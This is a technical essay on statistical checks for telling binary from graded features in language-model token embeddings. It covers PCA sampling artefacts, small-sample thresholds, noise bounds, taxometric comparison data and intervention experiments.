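Elhaik (2022) later disputed PCA itself, arguing in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* that researchers can get almost any result they want by changing the samples. He demonstrated this with colours, treating red, green and blue values as three genetic markers. Red is (1, 0, 0), Green is (0, 1, 0), Blue is (0, 0, 1) and Black is (0, 0, 0), so Black is one unit from each of the others.

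With equal numbers of each colour, Black appears in the middle of a plot of PC1 and PC2, 0.82 units from each of the others. Another of Elhaik's examples has 200 Black samples, 10 Red, 10 Green and 5 Blue. The colours haven't changed, but on the plot Black is now about 1.00 units from Red and Green and only 0.07 from Blue. In Elhaik's story, a research group uses this result to claim that Black has a Blue origin.

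A small group contributes little variance. If a share p of the samples is d units away from the rest, the variance in that direction is p(1 − p)d². Blue has the fewest samples, so the first two components mostly capture Red and Green, and the difference between Blue and Black appears on PC3.

Elhaik found similar effects in human data. With samples of 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, Europeans fell between Africans and East Asians. He concluded that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. William Amos, a Cambridge professor not involved in the work, agreed with the concern. In Technology Networks' *Flaws in Popular Genetic Method Identified*, he warned that researchers who run PCA several times will be tempted to choose the output that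 "makes the best story".

McVean had already explained much of this behaviour mathematically in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (2009). When a sample contains two groups, the distance d between them on PC1 depends on how much they differ, while their distances from zero also depend on their relative sizes. If 80 per cent of the samples are in one group, that group lies at 0.2d and the other at −0.8d. For tokens with a binary feature, the smaller group would therefore lie four times as far from zero, although the feature doesn't vary in degree. McVean also showed that uneven sampling distorts the PCA map of populations arranged on a regular grid, and recommended sampling equal numbers from each population.

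*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted on GitHub by dshriner, reworks the colour example to separate two steps of PCA. The first step rotates the data to new axes, and the second discards some of them. This answers part of the criticism, because rotation preserves every distance. Black is still one unit from Blue if the plot includes PC3. The misleading result comes from discarding a component that contains a third of the original dimensions.

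Elhaik's examples still show that a two-component plot can't establish which groups are close, and that reporting only one selection of samples can mislead. They don't show that distances in the full data are wrong. For t1 to t10, an analyst can compare distances on the plot with distances between the full embeddings, and report how PC1 changes with the set of tokens.

### Ten tokens in thousands of dimensions

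With very few tokens, even a carefully balanced set can produce a strong correlation by chance. Ten embeddings in general position, meaning that none is redundant, have nine principal components after centring. The centred labels are also a list of ten numbers that add up to zero, so they lie in the same nine-dimensional space as the scores. The nine sets of scores are at right angles to one another, and a token set's correlation with each component is the cosine between the labels and those scores. By Pythagoras' theorem,

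r₁² + r₂² + … + r₉² = 1

The average squared correlation is therefore 1/9, so at least one component must have a correlation of at least 0.33 in absolute value. This is true for any label, including the number of letters in each token or a random ordering. If the labels are random, the largest of the nine correlations averages about 0.63 in absolute value.

A linear probe can combine all nine components, which is why it fits any ten labels exactly.

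If the analyst chooses one component in advance, its correlation with the label will by chance exceed 0.63 in size only 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of three components raises the 5 per cent threshold to 0.73. Two of the squared correlations can't both exceed one half, so two components can't both reach 0.73, and the chance that one of the three does is exactly three times the chance for a single component.

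The thresholds fall as the number of tokens rises:

| Tokens | Components | Best correlation is at least | 5% threshold, one component | 5% threshold, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

These values can be compared with the correlations for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were 0.81 for the ten digits and 0.41 for the twelve months. The best of three components would reach 0.81 by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the digits probably have some order. But the paper also compared layers, so a high value had more chances to occur by luck. If the layers amounted to ten independent attempts, the probability would rise to about 13 per cent. The true figure is probably much closer to 1.4 per cent, because hidden states change gradually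 from layer to layer and the correlations were similar throughout the model.

The months' correlation of 0.41 is not evidence that they lie on a line. For twelve tokens, the best correlation among three components reaches that value by chance nearly half the time, and the 5 per cent threshold is about 0.67. For the same reason, the correlation isn't evidence of a circle or any other particular arrangement.

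By contrast, random labels would almost never reach the correlation of 0.96 for the 15 items in the small transformers, even with several components and many saved versions to choose from. None of these calculations distinguishes a binary feature from a graded one, since two groups of five would also pass both thresholds for ten tokens.

### What PCA returns from noise

PCA always returns components in order of variance, even if the vectors are random. Random-matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, predicts how much variance each component should have in that case. For N vectors with D independent random coordinates, all with standard deviation σ, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the singular values should lie approximately between

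σ(√D − √N) and σ(√D + √N)

Centring ten vectors leaves nine dimensions, so N is 9 here. With 4,096 coordinates, every component should have between 10.1 and 12.2 per cent of the variance. A PC1 with 40 per cent is far outside this range, so the vectors are not noise of this kind.

They could still be noise of another kind. If most of the variation is in 50 directions instead of 4,096, the upper limit rises to over 22 per cent. One long vector has an even larger effect. If ten random vectors are at right angles to each other, nine of length 1 and one of length 3, PC1 accounts for 51 per cent of the variance and separates the long vector from the rest. Trained embeddings have both problems, because their coordinates are not independent and their lengths vary with token frequency.

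Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used the law to look for learned structure in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama. The weights follow the law before training, so singular values outside its range afterwards suggest that the model has learned something. To check this, they compared the directions corresponding to the singular values with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. The overlap was usually high for singular values outside the range and low for those inside it.

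Some of the outliers were unusually small singular values. Removing them made the models' predictions worse, especially after fine-tuning. The common practice of treating only the largest components as meaningful could therefore discard learned information.

This work tested attention and feed-forward matrices, which have hundreds or thousands of rows, not embedding matrices. The law is only approximate for a set of ten tokens. It also can't be used to identify what a model has learned, because a PC1 outside the range for noise could reflect frequency, capitalisation or one unusual token as easily as the label.

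A feature can also be too weak for PCA to find. *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* explains that a calculated component aligns with the true one only if the true one's variance is above a threshold. Below it, the two are at right angles. McVean tested this by simulating 80 genomes from one population and 20 from another. With 1,000 or more markers, PC1 separated the populations. With 10 markers, it still showed separate groups, but they were random and unrelated to the populations.

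For embeddings with random remainders of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a similar threshold applies to the sum of the squared positions along the feature:

Σ sᵢ² > √(N/D)

With ten tokens, the right-hand side is 0.049, so the typical position must be at least 0.07 from zero. The theory describes large sets, but with only ten tokens the change at this threshold is gradual. A binary feature at −0.1 and 0.1 would be just above the threshold, so PC1 should partly reflect it.

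Even then, PC1 would point mostly in directions other than the feature's. A component's direction is a weighted sum of the centred embeddings. Suppose PC1 separates the two groups perfectly, with weights of −1/√10 for t1 to t5 and 1/√10 for t6 to t10. The feature then contributes a vector of length 0.32 to the sum, while the ten remainders contribute one of length 1, so the cosine between PC1 and the feature direction is only 0.30. PC1 could therefore sort these ten tokens correctly but sort the rest of the vocabulary poorly.

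### Naming a direction from its nearest tokens

Researchers often try to interpret a direction by listing the tokens with the highest cosines to it, but even a random direction can seem to have a meaning when read this way. In GPT-2 large, which has about 50,000 tokens and 1,280 coordinates per embedding, the ten tokens nearest to a random vector are usually unrelated. For example, " female" and " alt" can appear in the same list although the cosine between them is only 0.06. But in roughly one list in five, several tokens have something in common, such as being third-person singular verbs in the present tense.

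The tokens nearest to a given direction are still far from it. If the token embeddings were random too, their cosines with the direction would typically have a magnitude of about 0.03. Among 50,000 tokens, the ten highest cosines would be only about 0.10 to 0.12, so even the closest token would have only about 1.4 per cent of its squared length along the direction. The list of nearest tokens shows their ranking but not how small their cosines are.

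The risk grows when an analyst examines several components. Nine components have 18 ends, each with its own list of tokens. If one list in five seems to have a theme by chance and the lists are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. Themes are also easy to find after seeing the lists, because the analyst can accept any shared meaning, grammatical form or spelling. Choosing a theme in advance and counting how many tokens match it would make a coincidence much less likely.

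A list of nearest tokens can't show whether a feature is binary or graded, even when the feature's name is correct. The highest tokens on a scale of size might be "huge", "vast" and "enormous", and a binary feature for large things could give the same list. The list leaves out the tokens in the middle, which would distinguish the two.

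## Which checks separate a binary from a graded feature?

The most direct check is whether the label still orders the tokens within each apparent group. If it does, the tokens differ by more than their group. With only five tokens per group, this check often misses a real scale, so other tests are needed too. The most useful ones compare how well different shapes predict a left-out token, or simulate data under both hypotheses and run the same analysis on each set.

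### Order inside the groups

In *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) state the principle for psychology that members of a true category are alike, whereas members of a group formed by dividing a dimension differ from one another.

Suppose an analyst splits the ten tokens after t5 and correlates score with label separately in t1 to t5 and in t6 to t10. For an exact line, both correlations are 1. For a step with random noise, they average 0. Real scores fall in between, as these invented ones do:

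| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | t7 | t8 | t9 | t10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 score | −3.9 | −4.1 | −1.6 | −3.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The correlation across all ten is 0.94. Within the lower group it is 0.81, and within the upper group 0.74.

Neither of these within-group values is significant. A correlation r corresponds to a t statistic with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and the 5 per cent threshold is

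r = t/√(t² + n − 2)

For five tokens, t is 3.18 and the threshold is 0.88. To lower the threshold, the analyst can pool the two groups by subtracting each group's average from its scores and labels, then correlating all ten pairs. Removing two averages leaves seven degrees of freedom, so t is 2.36 and the threshold falls to 0.67. The pooled correlation of the invented scores is 0.77, which passes.

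The test has low power even when pooled. On an evenly spaced scale with unit steps and noise of 1.6 units, which typically gives an overall correlation of about 0.87, a single group of five would reach significance only 28 per cent of the time, and the pooled test 67 per cent. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence for a binary feature. Even a pooled correlation of exactly 0 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.66 to 0.66.

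It is more informative to estimate the slope and the jump together:

score = a + b × label + g × group

where group is 0 for t1 to t5 and 1 for t6 to t10. A line has g = 0, and a step has b = 0. For the invented scores, b is 0.87, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.50, and g is 0.68, with an interval from −2.97 to 4.32. So there is a slope, but the data can't rule out an additional jump as large as four ordinary steps.

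A binary property can also pass the within-group test if token frequency spreads out the tokens in each group in the same order as their labels, as in the earlier example of tokens from positive and negative texts.

### Choosing the cut

The analyst has to choose the cut after t5 without using the scores, because cutting at the widest gap favours the binary hypothesis. Suppose the feature is graded in even steps of one unit, but noise lowers t5 by one unit and raises t6 by one. The gap between them is then three units, so an analyst using the widest gap would cut there. The same noise also lowers the slope within each group from 1 to 0.8.

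The tokens could be split at any of nine gaps, and one gap will often look like a jump by chance. If each gap independently had a 5 per cent chance of looking like a jump, at least one would do so 37 per cent of the time. Neighbouring gaps share a token, so they aren't independent, but the problem remains.

A misplaced cut does the opposite and makes a binary feature look graded. If the feature is an exact step after t5 and the analyst cuts after t6, the lower group contains five tokens at −1 and one at +1. The pooled within-group correlation is then 0.58.

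An analyst can choose where to split the tokens using their meaning (such as the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers), another model, or a separate set of tokens. These are better guides than the break in a centred cosine table, because that break falls at the average of the chosen tokens. If the analyst has to use the scores to choose the cut, they must repeat the same search on every simulated or shuffled dataset.

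### Step, line and curve on left-out tokens

A more flexible shape always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a simpler shape that is a special case of it. To compare shapes fairly, the analyst leaves out one token, fits each shape to the other nine, predicts the missing score, and repeats this for all ten tokens.

The table gives the typical prediction error for three arrangements, each with the same spread as the even scale and noise of 1.6 units. The step uses a fixed cut after t5, and the smooth curve is a cubic.

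| True arrangement | Error of step | Error of line | Error of cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.91 |
| Even scale | 2.51 | 1.80 | 2.41 |
| Long-range wave | 2.36 | 1.85 | 2.41 |

The comparison separates a step from the other two arrangements, but it can't identify the wave. Even when the scores crowd at the ends, the line predicts better than the cubic. The cubic has four adjustable numbers and predicts poorly when t1 or t10 is missing, because it must extrapolate beyond the remaining tokens. With ten noisy tokens, if the line predicts best, that shows the feature is graded but not that the scores follow a straight line.

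For the invented scores, the errors are 1.98 for the step, 1.21 for the line and 1.71 for the cubic.

PCA complicates this check because PC1 depends on the token the analyst wants to leave out. Each token's own remainder pulls PC1 towards it and moves its score away from zero. Computing PC1 from the other nine removes this pull, but the left-out token's score is then too close to zero. With the even scale and remainders of length 10, it would be less than half as far from zero as it otherwise would. One solution is to take the direction from other tokens with the same labels, such as capitalised forms, and measure the spacing on the original ten.

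### Why two peaks are not enough

Another approach is to ignore the labels and look for two peaks in the distribution of scores. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the standard method. The empirical distribution function gives the share of scores at or below each value. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this function and the distribution function of the closest single-peaked distribution.

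The test rejects a single peak only when the dip is larger than chance would explain. Hartigan and Hartigan calibrate it on the uniform distribution, which in large samples is the one-peaked case hardest to distinguish from multiple peaks. Software takes the p-value from a table or simulates it, according to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*. With ten tokens, the dip ranges from 0.05 for evenly spaced scores to 0.25 for two groups of five identical scores, and 0.25 is the maximum for a sample of any size.

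*Sparse clusterability* describes how to use the test on vectors with many coordinates, by first reducing them to one dimension, as PC1 does. But the test can miss two groups that overlap, so finding only one peak doesn't prove that a feature is graded. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, a simulation drew 15,500 points from each of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The test detected two peaks reliably only when the centres were at least about 2.4 apart. An equal mixture of two such curves has only one peak until the distance exceeds 2, so no test for peaks can find groups closer than that.

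Two peaks don't prove that a feature is binary. The long-range wave has peaks at both ends, and its dip statistic stays near 0.06 however many tokens the analyst adds, so the dip test will reject a single peak if the sample is large enough. A graded feature will also show two peaks if the token set leaves out the middle of its scale.

A simpler measure, the bimodality coefficient, is (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis. *Good things peak in pairs* explains that researchers take values above 0.555 to indicate two peaks, but that the coefficient has no proper significance test. The threshold is almost exactly 5/9, the value for a long, even scale. The long-range wave scores 0.67, so it would count as bimodal. The paper recommends trusting a finding of two peaks mainly when the coefficient and the dip test agree, but on a large sample from the wave, both would indicate two peaks even though the feature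 is graded.

Another check is to fit a mixture model, which describes the scores as a sum of bell curves, one for each group, and compare the fit of one curve with that of two. *The Bimodality Index*, a paper on gene activity in cancer, tested this approach on data drawn from a single bell curve and found almost no false discoveries with samples of 200 or more. That result depends on the true distribution being a bell curve. Scores spread evenly along a scale have a flat distribution, so with enough tokens, two bell curves will fit them better than one even without two groups. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) similarly argues that when studies sort people into classes by how they change over time, the classes often approximate a continuum.

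### Simulating both hypotheses

All these tests compare the data with an ideal case that may not resemble ten token embeddings. One can instead simulate a binary feature and a graded one with the same number of tokens, noise level and token frequencies as the real data, run the same analysis on both, and see which gives results like the real ones.

This method comes from psychology, where researchers have long debated whether conditions such as depression are separate categories or points on a continuum. In the 1960s, Paul Meehl began developing taxometrics, a family of procedures for answering this question. Researchers originally judged the graphs these procedures produce by eye, against a few ideal examples. In 2007, Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron replaced the examples with comparison data, which are artificial datasets that copy the sample size, distributions and correlations of the real data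 but have a known structure. *Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) describes this as standard practice.

One of Meehl's procedures, MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), adapts easily to tokens. The analyst sorts them by label and, for every possible cut, subtracts the average score below it from the average above it. An even scale gives the same difference, 5, at every cut, whereas a binary feature gives a peak at its boundary. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, give the formula that compares such curves:

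CCFI = D/(D + C)

D is the root-mean-square distance between the real curve and the simulated curve for a dimension, and C is the corresponding distance to the simulated curve for two categories. The index runs from 0 for a dimension to 1 for categories. The table gives the index for four noise-free arrangements with the same spread. It shows only the first five cuts because the curves are symmetrical.

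| Arrangement | After t1 | After t2 | After t3 | After t4 | After t5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scale | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Long-range wave | 4.46 | 4.77 | 5.00 | 5.14 | 5.19 | 0.24 |
| Even scale plus one binary feature | 4.24 | 4.44 | 4.71 | 5.06 | 5.56 | 0.41 |
| Binary | 3.19 | 3.59 | 4.10 | 4.79 | 5.74 | 1 |

The index correctly places the wave nearer to a scale. The mixture, which contains both kinds of feature equally, scores 0.41. Ruscio and Wang advise drawing no conclusion from values between 0.40 and 0.60, so this result would count as ambiguous.

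The method distinguishes categories from dimensions well on psychological data. Ruscio and colleagues report that an earlier study, which averaged the index over several procedures, classified 98.0 per cent of simulated samples correctly with a single threshold at 0.50. Excluding the 5.2 per cent of samples that scored between 0.45 and 0.55 raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent. In Ruscio and colleagues' own simulations, MAMBAC alone classified 94.4 per cent correctly. Haslam (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, reviewed 317 findings from real data that used comparison data, and those supporting dimensions outnumbered those supporting categories five to one.

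These figures come from simulated samples of 300 to 1,000 cases, far more than ten tokens. Ruscio and Wang recommend at least 300 cases, with at least 50 in the smaller group. With ten scores and noise of 1.6 units, an analyst using the best possible test would choose the wrong hypothesis 7 per cent of the time, even if they already knew the cut, the noise and the size of both patterns. The numbers from 0 to 999 would meet the recommended sample size in models that store each as a single token.

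A realistic simulation has to start from vectors rather than scores. The analyst can use the embeddings of other tokens with matching frequencies as the remainders, then add step or scale positions along one direction. The analyst should size the feature so that the overall correlation is similar to the real one. Each simulated set then goes through the same centring, PCA, choice of component and choice of cut as the real embeddings. A third version with no added feature shows how much order token frequency alone produces. A fourth version, using the wave, would show whether crowding leads the analyst to see groups that aren't there.

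The index only shows which of two hypotheses fits the data better, and both may fit poorly. The analyst should also check that the real result lies within the range of results simulated under the better-fitting hypothesis.

### Shuffled labels and repeated training runs

A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including any search for the best component. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as strong as the real one.

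Shuffling all ten labels can't separate a binary feature from a graded one. An exact step has a correlation of 0.87 with the label, and only 2 of the 252 ways to assign five labels to each group give a correlation that large in either direction, so the step passes the test with a p-value of 0.008. To test for a scale, the analyst should shuffle labels only within each group, which keeps the gap between the groups but destroys the order inside them. This gives 120 × 120, or 14,400, arrangements, enough for a precise p-value.

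A small p-value doesn't show what caused the order. If token frequency rises with the label, shuffling the labels breaks their link to frequency as well as their link to the embeddings, so the analyst still needs the frequency checks described earlier.

Training several models on the same text from different random starting values helps with another kind of noise, the part of the remainders that depends on those values. The analyst can't average the embeddings themselves, because their directions also differ between runs. Dot products don't change under rotation, so the analyst can average the centred Gram matrices instead, provided the runs give vectors of similar length.

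If the noise of 1.6 units were independent in each run, averaging scores over four runs would halve it, and the best possible test's error rate would fall from 7 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But frequency, co-occurrence and the tokenizer are the same in every run, so averaging doesn't remove the noise they contribute. Averaging saved versions from one run reduces noise less than averaging separate runs, because the saved versions share a starting point and most of their training.

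### Tests for multi-dimensional features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, developed two measures for the related problem of whether a feature with several dimensions, such as a circle of weekdays, is a combination of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together.

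The separability index measures independence as the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. Mutual information is how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points in a narrow band whose half-width is 0.1 times the points' typical distance from the band's centre line. A high share suggests that many points belong to a simpler feature. A cluster of weekday features in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Among 1,000 clusters ranked as candidates for irreducible features, the weekday cluster came 9th, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th.

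Neither measure was designed to distinguish a binary feature from a graded one. If the remainders are independent of the feature, a straight scale and a step are both separable, so separability doesn't distinguish them. The mixture index is more promising when applied along one direction. If ten scores form two groups of five identical values, a band can cover one whole group and the index is 0.5, whereas ten evenly spaced scores give 0.1. But this advantage shrinks quickly with noise. If the standard deviation within each group is a tenth of the gap between the groups, the two-group index falls from 0.5 to about 0.26 when there are many tokens.

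Ten tokens are also too few for the separability index. Engels and colleagues estimate mutual information by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. At any angle where all ten points fall in different rows and columns, the estimate is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, whether or not the axes are related. The estimate for the weekday cluster, which has far more points, was less than a third of that.

Another of their experiments suggests a more useful check. The weekday names occupied separate points on the circle in the hidden states of Mistral 7B, a language model, with nothing in between. The researchers then gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday", which landed nearer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which landed nearer to Tuesday. An analyst could similarly test whether "five and a half" lands between "five" and "six". The phrase has no embedding row of its own, so the check applies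 only to hidden states, but it can show whether later layers can represent values between those of the tokens.

### Moving a token along the direction

All the checks so far describe where the vectors are. An intervention tests what the model does with them. The analyst replaces the embedding e of one token with

e + αv

and increases α in small steps, so that the token moves from the position of t1 to that of t10 while everything else about it stays the same. At each step, the analyst records the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The difference between the logits of "small" and "large" might rise steadily or jump at one point.

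A later layer can turn a graded input into a jump in the logit difference, so a jump doesn't show that the feature is binary. Suppose the logit difference is 4 × tanh(2s), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. On the even scale, the difference is −3.05 for t5, 3.05 for t6, 3.98 for t7 and 4.00 for t10. It is nearly the same for the top four tokens, even though their embeddings are evenly spaced.

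A steady slope doesn't prove that the feature is graded either. If the tokens occupy only two positions and the model multiplies s by a constant, moving a token gradually from one position to the other still changes the output smoothly, even though no token occupies the positions in between.

Swapping real positions is more informative. The analyst exchanges the components of t6 and t10 along v and leaves the rest of each embedding unchanged. With an exact binary feature, nothing changes because the two components are equal. With a graded feature that the model uses, each token's output should move towards the other's. Testing prompts with different thresholds helps to detect a graded scale, since the swap may affect the output when the model is asked whether something is larger than t8, even if it has no visible effect when the question is about t5.

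Engels and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of the sweep. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the model's internal vector for the weekday over a grid of 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the angle, which is good evidence that the model uses the circle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, which has to change abruptly somewhere even if the logits change smoothly. An analyst who wants to tell abrupt changes from gradual ones should record the logits themselves.

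Any intervention also needs a control, because a large enough change in any direction could disrupt the model. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used random directions as the control. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, they studied bracket depth, Python indentation, table position and the size of numbers. For each property, they averaged the hidden states for each value, ran PCA on the averages and kept the first three components. They then replaced a token's coordinates on those components with those of a token with a different value, and measured how much worse a linear probe performed.

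| Property in Gemma-2-2B | Probe accuracy before | Drop, first three components | Drop, three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.496 | 0.342 | 0.002 |
| Indentation | 0.926 | 0.492 | −0.001 |
| Table row | 0.718 | 0.583 | 0.009 |
| Table column | 0.919 | 0.738 | below 0.001 |

The other two models gave similar results for these properties. Numbers were less clear. Bassi and Tomar write that the first drop was more than 28 times the second in every case, but for numbers in Qwen3-4B their own figures are 22.2 and 3.10, a ratio of only about 7. (These drops are in R², which has no lower limit, so they can exceed 1.)

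Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, three of them contain on average 0.15 per cent of a vector's squared length, so swapping them changes almost nothing. Three components with similar variance but no relation to the label would be a harder test. Bassi and Tomar also acknowledge that the experiment measured only what a probe could decode, not the effect on the model's output.

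It also does not separate a binary feature from a graded one, since swapping the positions of a binary feature would also cause probe errors. This matters for their bracket results, where PC1 accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance between the averages in the middle and later layers, which they interpret as a one-dimensional curve. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the rest, while depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical cosines. A feature that only separated depth 0 from the other ten depths would give PC1 all the variance and still correlate with depth at 0.50. Cosines ignore length, so the deeper brackets could still be in order along PC1. Correlating their PC1 scores with depth, leaving out depth 0, would test this.

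### An order of work for the ten tokens

The cheapest checks should come first, and the analyst should settle the choices before seeing any scores.

1. Fix the tokens, labels, component and cut. The set should cover the middle of the scale, use one written form, and include tokens whose frequencies don't follow the label. Here the choices are PC1 and a cut after t5.
2. Shuffle all the labels to check for any relation at all. The invented scores correlate with the label at 0.94, which fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would match.
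3. Test the order within the groups, and report the slope and the jump with their intervals. The pooled correlation is 0.77, above the threshold of 0.67.
4. Compare the errors on left-out tokens. The line wins, with 1.21 against 1.98 for the step.
5. Simulate both hypotheses. If the analyst simulates only the scores, fitting the size of each pattern to the data, the index is 0.20, well below 0.40.
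6. Repeat the analysis on other training runs, or on the same words in another written form.
7. Swap positions within a group and record the logits, with directions of similar variance as controls.

The invented scores meet the criteria for a graded feature in steps 2 to 5. Steps 6 and 7 would show whether the order is stable and whether the model uses it.

Calling a feature binary should require equally strong evidence. The interval for the slope has to be narrow enough to show that any rise within a group is small compared with the jump, so failing to find a slope is not enough. A step also has to fit better than a slope on left-out tokens and in the simulation. If the slope and the jump are both clearly above zero, the feature should be described as a scale with a step in it.

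"Undecided" is a valid result. *Comparing the Relative Fit of Categorical and Dimensional Latent Variable Models* (2010) treats ambiguous evidence as a third outcome, alongside strong evidence for categories and strong evidence for dimensions. An analyst of token embeddings should report "undecided" when the checks disagree, when the index falls between 0.40 and 0.60, when noise would hide a slope of the expected size, or when frequency follows the label so closely that no adjustment can separate them.

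Swapping the scores of t4 and t5 would be enough to make the result for the invented set undecided. The line would still predict left-out tokens better than the step, with an error of 1.49 against 1.98, but the pooled within-group correlation would fall to 0.63, below the threshold. The analyst would then need more tokens or more training runs, because further tests on the same ten scores would reuse the same noise.
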